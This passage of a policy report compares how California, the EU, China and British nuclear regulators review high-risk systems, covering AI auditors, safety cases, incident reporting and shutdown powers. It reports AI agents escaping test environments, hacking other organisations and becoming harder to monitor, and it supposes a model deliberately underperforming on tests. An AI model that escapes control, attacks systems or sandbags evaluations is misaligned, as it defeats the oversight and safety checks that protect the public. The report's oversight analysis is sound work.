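*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends starting with disclosure. Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is an attempt to collect evidence for better rules in the meantime. Companies design their own precautions, and public bodies check their claims. The checking is the weaker part because SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. The report itself concludes that California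 needs a stronger system of evaluation.

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising IVOs and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The law, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an IVO. An IVO must report to the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on its findings about any model.

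Earlier versions of the bill gave reviewers more influence. The spring 2025 version would have protected a developer from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This would have given developers equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. Another early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), only told courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case.

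By June 2026, the bill would have set up a state commission to write safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that reviewers would have judged whether a model's risk was appropriate, given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse, the people it affected, and how severe and likely the harms were. This was a loose standard of acceptance. Legislators later dropped the commission and the standards. An IVO still has to be good at assessing risk, but no one has defined how much risk is too much. It proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for recognition. BSA, a software industry association, complains that the bill sets few objective minimum qualifications for reviewers.

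AB 1405, enacted on the same day, governs the auditors' conduct. The state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state AI law. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists rules on independence. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or personal tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

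An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final version mentions no such period, so auditors can apparently take a job there as soon as the audit ends. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

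### Other states and the first lawsuit

Illinois goes further than California in requiring annual independent compliance audits. Its SB 315 requires them from 2028, as Tam notes, a year before California has to open its register. These audits can show whether a developer meets its obligations, but a developer could comply fully with a weak safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to SB 53.

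No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public. On 16 November, however, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. Both are general legal claims that long predate frontier AI. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

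No court has tested the allegations, but they illustrate how hard it is for a state to find out what happens inside an AI company. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, a reviewer who had agreed on access in advance would have had a big advantage over a prosecutor asking for it afterwards.

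### What the November report proposes

Newsom published the experts' recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The four experts included Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who studies how to design legal and regulatory systems for AI. The table compares current law with their main proposals, as CalMatters and Random Lengths News describe them.

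| Subject | California law now | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Voluntary | Compulsory throughout training, development and deployment |
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for every developer |
| Reviewers | The state will recognise IVOs once it has written the criteria | The state licenses reviewers, can revoke licences and might assign reviewers to developers |
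| Incident reports | Within 15 days, for a narrow set of incidents | Within 48 hours, for a wider set |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power | Developers show that they can shut models down, and the state can order it |
| AI used to build AI | No limit | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can cap it |

Reviewers would get involved much earlier than under the federal process, which concentrates on the weeks before release. But according to CalMatters' summary, a developer does not need a favourable review before it starts a training run or releases a model. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could order a shutdown only if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. Short of a shutdown, the reviewers' power would depend on the penalty legislators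 set for failing to meet the state's standards.

The cap on AI used to build AI is the most unusual proposal. The experts want to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes the cap as a limit on how much computing power a company can use for AI research done by AIs. He supports the plan, but the limit would be hard to define. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code and a company that runs thousands of agents to design its next model are both using AI to build AI. Reviewers would also have to verify the developer's figures for computing power, which METR could not do directly at Anthropic in 2025.

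Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin points out that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, and he thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to the rules than Congress is. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation. He co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53 before joining the company.

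### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Under SB 813, an IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must also be free of the company's control. These rules prevent direct bribery, but the IVO still has an incentive to please the company so that it will be hired again.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and could keep the contract for five more years. If an unfavourable report lowers the chance of keeping the contract by 20 percentage points, it costs the reviewer $1 million on average. The contract would still comply with SB 813, because the fee could be the same whatever the reviewer finds.

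This pressure comes from the need for access as well as from money. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them. The testimony is credible partly because it doesn't flatter METR, which is a nonprofit but still needs developers to give it access.

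Developers can also shop around for a lenient reviewer. If five licensed reviewers each had a 30% chance of accepting a certain weak safety case, and their judgments were independent, a developer who could consult all five before hiring one would have a 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, chance of finding at least one who would accept it. If the state picked the reviewer at random, the chance would be 30%. Real reviewers would probably agree more often than this, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

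The November report therefore suggests that California consider assigning reviewers to developers itself. This would depart from the usual practice, since the companies in the White House Accord will hire their own auditors and manufacturers in Europe pay the private bodies that certify medical devices. The experts also want to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. I think this is a mistake, because it widens the price gap between a thorough audit and a superficial one.

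### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested a similar reform in a field experiment. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year, and the plants chose and paid the auditor. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants for two years. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

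- Each plant received an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and measured the same chimneys and pipes again. These are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when about 59% actually did. Even if every reported violation was real, more than half of the clean reports (about 52 of every 93) were false. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the old results. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21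 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them, and California should take it seriously. But the researchers tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much random assignment would have achieved without central payment and back-checks. The November report, as CalMatters summarises it, proposes only random assignment.

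Back-checks would also be harder in AI. A back-checker can measure the dust from a chimney and compare it with the legal limit. In the safety case for the hypothetical model M, a second reviewer could rerun the scripts behind claim 2.1, that M fails five dangerous tasks, and get a comparable result. But they couldn't measure whether the five tasks cover every route to a biological attack (claim 1.1). Two honest experts could disagree, so paying them for accuracy would not work until an attack had settled the question.

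A second reviewer could re-examine a random fifth of the claims in each case. If the first reviewer had approved five weak claims, there would be about a 67% chance that the second would re-examine at least one of them. SB 813 requires the state to write procedures for removing IVOs that fall short of proper standards, but it does not provide for such checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

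The small number of developers and reviewers is another difficulty. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while California has a handful of frontier developers and not many more organisations that could review them competently. The experts also change employers. Besides Cuéllar, contributors to the Carnegie report have gone to OpenAI and to the state office that receives incident reports. If the state excludes every reviewer with a recent tie to a developer, it may have almost nobody left to assign. A single lottery could also assign a reviewer that understands monitoring software to a safety case that mainly concerns biology, so random assignment within several small groups of specialists would be more sensible.

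The Gujarat reforms also worked because the regulator could act on the auditors' readings, so plants had a reason to cut pollution once auditors reported honestly. California's current laws impose no comparable consequence on a developer if an IVO finds its safety case inadequate.

### What the reviewer has to see

A reviewer chosen and paid by the state may still depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, how computing power is allocated and governance records, and to interview staff. They would show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises. They would also let auditors choose their own criteria rather than just confirm the developer's, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

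They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on one system. At the higher levels, auditors take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. The second column gives the proposal's descriptions of the levels, and the last two columns apply them to the safety case for M.

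| Level | What the auditor does | What it could verify about M | What it could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Works at the best standard of current practice | M fails the tests when the auditor reruns them | Whether the developer left out worse results |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company | Staff accounts and internal records support the test report and the claim that nobody will steal M | Whether the records themselves are complete and genuine |
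| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Much of the record, against evidence the developer did not select | Whether a determined developer has hidden something important |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | The developer has not hidden a stronger version of M or an important test result | Whether the list of five tasks is complete, or the forecast of M's future abilities is right |

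Even an AAL-4 audit can only establish that the developer is honest, so the safety case could still be wrong. Experts would need to criticise the reasoning behind claims 1.1 and 3.1 in M's safety case, about the routes to an attack and the effect of better tools, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case did. Below AAL-4, both the evidence and the reasoning could be faulty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's reviews of Anthropic had elements of AAL-2 but covered only the risks in the company's reports. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work and better access if governments adopted the levels. Legislators should ask somebody else how much auditing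 at each level would cost, though the contributors' interests don't make the levels wrong.

California's SB 813 gives an IVO no right to see a developer's models, records or staff, so a developer that volunteers for a review can also decide how much access to give. Anthropic's proposal from June 2026 is more specific. The developer would still choose the independent evaluator, but would have to provide access to its most capable models, its unredacted risk report and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would publish a review stating any disagreement with the report's main claims, and could generally publish anything else that was not confidential, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review.

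## Mandatory review in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both legally require reviews of AI models. In the EU, the developer of a highly capable model must explain in writing why the model's risks are acceptable. This is close to a safety case, but the developer can put the model on sale without waiting for approval. In China, a company needs clearance before offering a generative AI service to the public, but officials mostly check the content of the service's answers.

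### The models that Europe covers

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could do widespread harm to public health, security or fundamental rights. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Congress sets its threshold ten times higher.

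The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so the Commission should usually learn of a model before training ends. The Commission has no power to approve the rest of the run.

The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but this does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

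Most leading developers have chosen to comply through a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its Safety and Security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, and that xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta has not signed and must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way. Signing the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

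### What a developer has to write

A signatory writes two main documents. The first is a company-wide safety framework, which divides each major risk into measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and lists the safeguards for each tier. The signatory must approve the framework at least two weeks before launch. Within five business days of approval, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office might therefore see a new framework only a week before launch.

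Every framework must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2025 rules had a gap on loss of control.

The second document, the Model Report, concerns a single model and is the closest thing in European law to an AI safety case. It must include:

- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail;
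- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would stop holding;
- an account of how the developer decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports by outside evaluators.

Much of the safety case for the hypothetical model M would fit this format. Its developer could define a tier as the ability to do one of the five listed biological tasks, and argue that M falls short of it by a comfortable margin. The developer would list the allowance of 10% extra training under the conditions that end the justification. If a developer lists these conditions honestly, the AI Office can use them as defeaters to watch for.

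The random samples make it harder to show the AI Office only flattering results, but five samples can miss a problem. If a model deliberately underperformed in 10% of its test runs, five random samples would include at least one such run only 41% of the time, though the office can ask for more samples.

The Model Report still falls short of a full safety case because a developer may estimate a risk in words, such as "moderate", without setting out the chain of claims that leads from test results to that estimate. Feakins and colleagues' complaint about missing arguments could therefore apply even to a report that has something under every heading.

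Developers must revise the report if something seriously undermines the justification, including an incident involving a similar model. They must also update it every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

The developer sets the acceptance criteria, applies them and decides whether to go ahead. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, the code forbids it to proceed until it has fixed the problem. But the developer does not need the AI Office's approval before release, whereas European authorities must approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it.

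The developer must send the AI Office the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as it promptly provides an interim version with the main justification.

This arrangement does not solve the incentive problem from the simple decision rule, so developers will tend to choose looser criteria than society would. The code does constrain them by requiring a written justification of their criteria, because the AI Office can compare the frameworks of competing companies and challenge the weakest. But the code sets no numerical limit on risk. It requires only that the criteria be "appropriate", and an official who objects after a launch has to show that the developer's criteria were not appropriate.

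The code is better at naming who is responsible. A company can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility by, among other things, putting an executive who runs research or products in charge of managing the risk, and a second executive, who runs neither research nor product development, in charge of monitoring how well this is done. To rely on this provision, OpenAI would need someone other than its vice president of research and safety to do the monitoring.

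### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models and must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A developer can skip external evaluation if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it cannot secure a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

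A developer at the frontier should rarely be able to use the first exception, because the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The requirements for treating the earlier model as a safe reference are weaker. If that model was released after the code, its developer must have judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, but the office need not have agreed with the report. One mistaken self-assessment could therefore excuse later models from outside evaluation.

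The second exception could matter more in practice, because few organisations can do this work. A developer might also offer so little time or access that good evaluators decline. The developer would have to explain its efforts to find evaluators in the Model Report, and the AI Office would have to decide whether those efforts were reasonable.

Under the code, an evaluator is independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. This definition is stricter than California's. The code does not specify how large a fee an evaluator can accept before it becomes dependent.

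After launch, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms would have better protected METR when it reviewed Anthropic's reports in 2026. Developers still choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

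### What the AI Office can do

For the first year, the Commission could discuss compliance with developers but could not penalize them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

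For a large developer, a fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales. A company that expected to gain more than this by launching early could accept the fine, so the power to take a model off the market is the more serious threat.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This can work well while both sides share information freely, but outsiders can't see what the Commission asked for, what it accepted or whether a developer changed anything.

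Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar figure for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. The staff can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the planned staff inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

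### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission faced its first test before its powers took effect. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their models' attacks on other organisations before disclosing the attacks publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The European rules on reporting such breaches cover much more than California's.

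The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported a spokesman's confirmation on 26 August.

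Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 had received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. That guidance could matter more than the questions, because the code lets developers decide so much about evaluators.

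In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It then asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission had the companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

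In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission had not fined any developer under these rules or ordered a model off the market.

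Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, especially as the incidents were technically complicated. Still, OpenAI stopped and restarted its training twice while the Commission asked questions and waited for answers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants the AI Office to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

Civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament make a more basic criticism in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs its own means of checking claims about computing power and test results. The EU also faces political pressure to be less strict. Donald Trump accuses it of using its technology laws against American companies, and a formal case against two of them would add to the dispute.

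### Models that are not yet on sale

The planned proceedings raise an unsettled legal question, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, the Act would apply.

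On this reading, the Commission gains authority over a test only after containment fails. Sources told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would let it examine what the companies did beforehand. The companies could reply that the exemption covers such research, and no court has ruled on the point.

The code itself is broader. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development, and to stop developing a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. But they must do the full assessment only before the model goes on the market and when a report needs updating. During training, they can rely on lighter tests at points they choose. None of these is a hold point at which the AI Office has to agree. A company might never have to write a separate Model Report for a model it used only to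 build its successor.

### How China clears a service

Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a German-language news agency report. In China, unlike in the EU, officials review these companies' services before the public can use them.

The legal basis is a set of interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice this takes in almost any chatbot open to the general public in mainland China. The process works roughly like this:

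1. The company checks its training data and its model's answers against a national standard and writes up the results.
2. It submits them to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data.
3. Provincial officials examine the documents and put their own questions to the model.
4. The national CAC reviews the file and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public list.

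A company that builds on someone else's cleared model can usually complete a simpler local registration. The measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover training or internal deployment.

### The Chinese test

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is based on a technical document from February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individual rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

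The company builds its own question banks, and these are the main pass marks:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
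| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The test in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. It includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture. American officials set no limit on refusals when they let Fable 5 return.

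The samples are large enough for their purpose. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of scoring 90% or more on 1,000 random questions. A company could still train its model on the question bank, which is one reason for officials to use their own questions.

But the test mostly covers content and very little catastrophic risk. A question about weapons might appear under terrorism, but it would count as one answer among 1,000. Nobody has to measure whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, break into a power company or evade its overseers. A pass mark of 90% would also make no sense for such dangers, because a single bad answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

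### Filings, refusals and penalties in China

The CAC had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the total passed 600 in late 2025. It lists the services that pass but not those that fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The interim measures set no deadline for a decision. In July 2024, an employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear. The model passed on the second attempt, and the process took months.

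That is a single account, but it resembles Dean Ball's complaint about unclear criteria in Washington. China does publish its pass marks, however. The CAC does not depend on developers for money, but it belongs to a government with a political interest in the answers, so its reviews may not be neutral.

Under the measures, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend services, while other laws provide for fines. In June 2025 the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. Unregistered services were one of several targets, and the CAC did not say how many of the products had not made the required filing.

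Chinese AI safety documents have begun to cover larger dangers. The 2024 technical document told providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but it included no test for these behaviors. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about weapons in more detail. The framework is guidance, and a company can complete a filing without satisfying it.

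### The same model under both regimes

Suppose that M could do two of the five biological tasks but gave polite, lawful answers to everyday questions. It could pass China's review. In Europe, its developer would have to identify the danger, explain why the remaining risk was acceptable and answer questions from the AI Office, although M might already be on sale by then. A harmless model whose answers about Chinese politics were too outspoken would fail in China, but nobody in Europe would object to it.

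Combining the European questions with the Chinese deadline would require the AI Office to accept a Model Report before launch, which would take a lot of work. The CAC cleared nearly one service per working day in 2024, which is possible with fixed questions and pass marks. By contrast, the outside review of DeepMind's scheming argument took about four person-months and covered only one kind of risk.

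If ten developers each released four major models a year, and reviewers spent four person-months per model on each of the four compulsory risks, the work would take 640 person-months a year, or about 53 full-time reviewers. These assumptions are only illustrative, and experienced reviewers with full access to the developer might work faster. The estimate is higher than the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit but well below the 160 that Pour Demain recommends. Advance approval of the most capable models would therefore require a larger office, but one of a feasible size.

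## Nuclear plants, offshore platforms and tall buildings

British nuclear plants and Australian offshore platforms may not operate until a regulator is satisfied with the operator's safety case. In England, developers of tall blocks of flats need a comparable approval before they start building. These regulators have had to settle questions still open for AI, such as how much risk is acceptable and what to do when applications arrive faster than reviewers can read them.

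### Permission to run a nuclear site

Nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case that identifies the limits within which the plant must run.

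Other conditions let ONR set hold points, which are stages of construction and commissioning that the licensee may not begin without its consent. A licence is therefore the first of many permissions. At Hinkley Point C in Somerset, EDF received its site licence in 2012 but needed a separate consent in 2018 before it could pour concrete for the first reactor's nuclear buildings. ONR can also direct a licensee to shut an operation down.

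Inspectors judge safety cases against the Safety Assessment Principles. ONR consulted on a new edition between July and September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The draft (*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, 2026) tells inspectors to sample the case rather than check all of it, and to look most closely where the danger is greatest or the design is new. The people directly responsible for safety must own the case. If AI has substantially influenced the case's content, the licensee should tell the reader.

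Under the draft, the case should also differ at each stage of a plant's life. An early design needs mostly claims and statements of intent, while an operating plant needs developed arguments and evidence. The licensee must keep the case up to date and review it comprehensively at regular intervals. Feakins and colleagues found that AI safety cases lack this lifelong process.

### As low as reasonably practicable

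The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which ONR treats as equivalent to ALARP. British law does not set a level of risk at which an employer has done enough. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

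Suppose that a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 500 people, and has 40 years left to run. An extra cooling pump would halve the chance. On average, the pump would save

0.000005 × 40 × 500 = 0.1 lives.

At £2 million per life, the benefit is £200,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means a cost of more than ten times the benefit, the operator has to buy the pump if it costs £1 million but can refuse if it costs £5 million. All these figures are invented, and the law does not set the multiplier.

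Inspectors often start with established good practice, and the Safety Assessment Principles are one source of it. An AI regulator would probably have to do the same, because nobody can yet calculate how much risk an extra month of testing removes, even though a developer can say what it costs.

### The numerical levels

ONR does use numbers to decide where inspectors should concentrate. These numbers come from a framework for tolerable risk that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator, extended in 2001. Under this framework, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both.

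For accidents, the draft principles give each measure an upper "basic safety level" and a lower "regulatory focus level":

| Yearly risk from accidents | Basic safety level | Regulatory focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A radiation dose of 10 to 100 millisieverts to someone off the site | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A dose above 1,000 millisieverts to someone off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
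| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The last row is closest to the catastrophes that worry AI researchers. Its lower level happens to match the limit in the safety case for the hypothetical model M, although M's limit was for an attack that killed at least 1,000 people. Even at the upper level, ten sites running for 40 years would together have about a 0.4% chance of such an accident.

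These levels have no legal force. An old plant above the basic safety level may keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise, inspectors should consider closing it. They should stop asking for improvements when the risk is below the regulatory focus level, if the estimate is credible. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the previous edition, called the lower level an "objective". The new draft states that it isn't a target.

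Nuclear engineers can estimate such small risks without waiting for accidents because they know how often the parts fail. In a probabilistic safety analysis, they trace each fault through the safeguards that should stop it. For example, a cooling system might fail once every ten years, its backup one time in 1,000, and the containment one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the yearly frequency of all three happening together is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million. AI developers have no comparable record of how often each safeguard fails.

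Even with this data, ONR does not rely entirely on calculated risks. Under the 2014 principles, operators of the most dangerous plants must also plan for severe accidents that they calculate to be very unlikely, because their analysis could be wrong or incomplete. The new draft lets inspectors focus on the hazard itself when the risk is poorly understood. For M, they would ask what it could do with its safeguards switched off.

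The draft also says that an operator may not justify a temporary period of higher risk solely by its short length, or by averaging the risk over a longer time, and that inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending the period. A developer applying these rules could not defend a training run just by saying that it would last three weeks.

### How the UK EPR got through design assessment

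A company can ask ONR and the environmental regulators to assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site or applied for a licence. This is called generic design assessment, and it lets the company change the design while changes are still cheap. The companies behind the EPR, a large French reactor, began the process in 2007.

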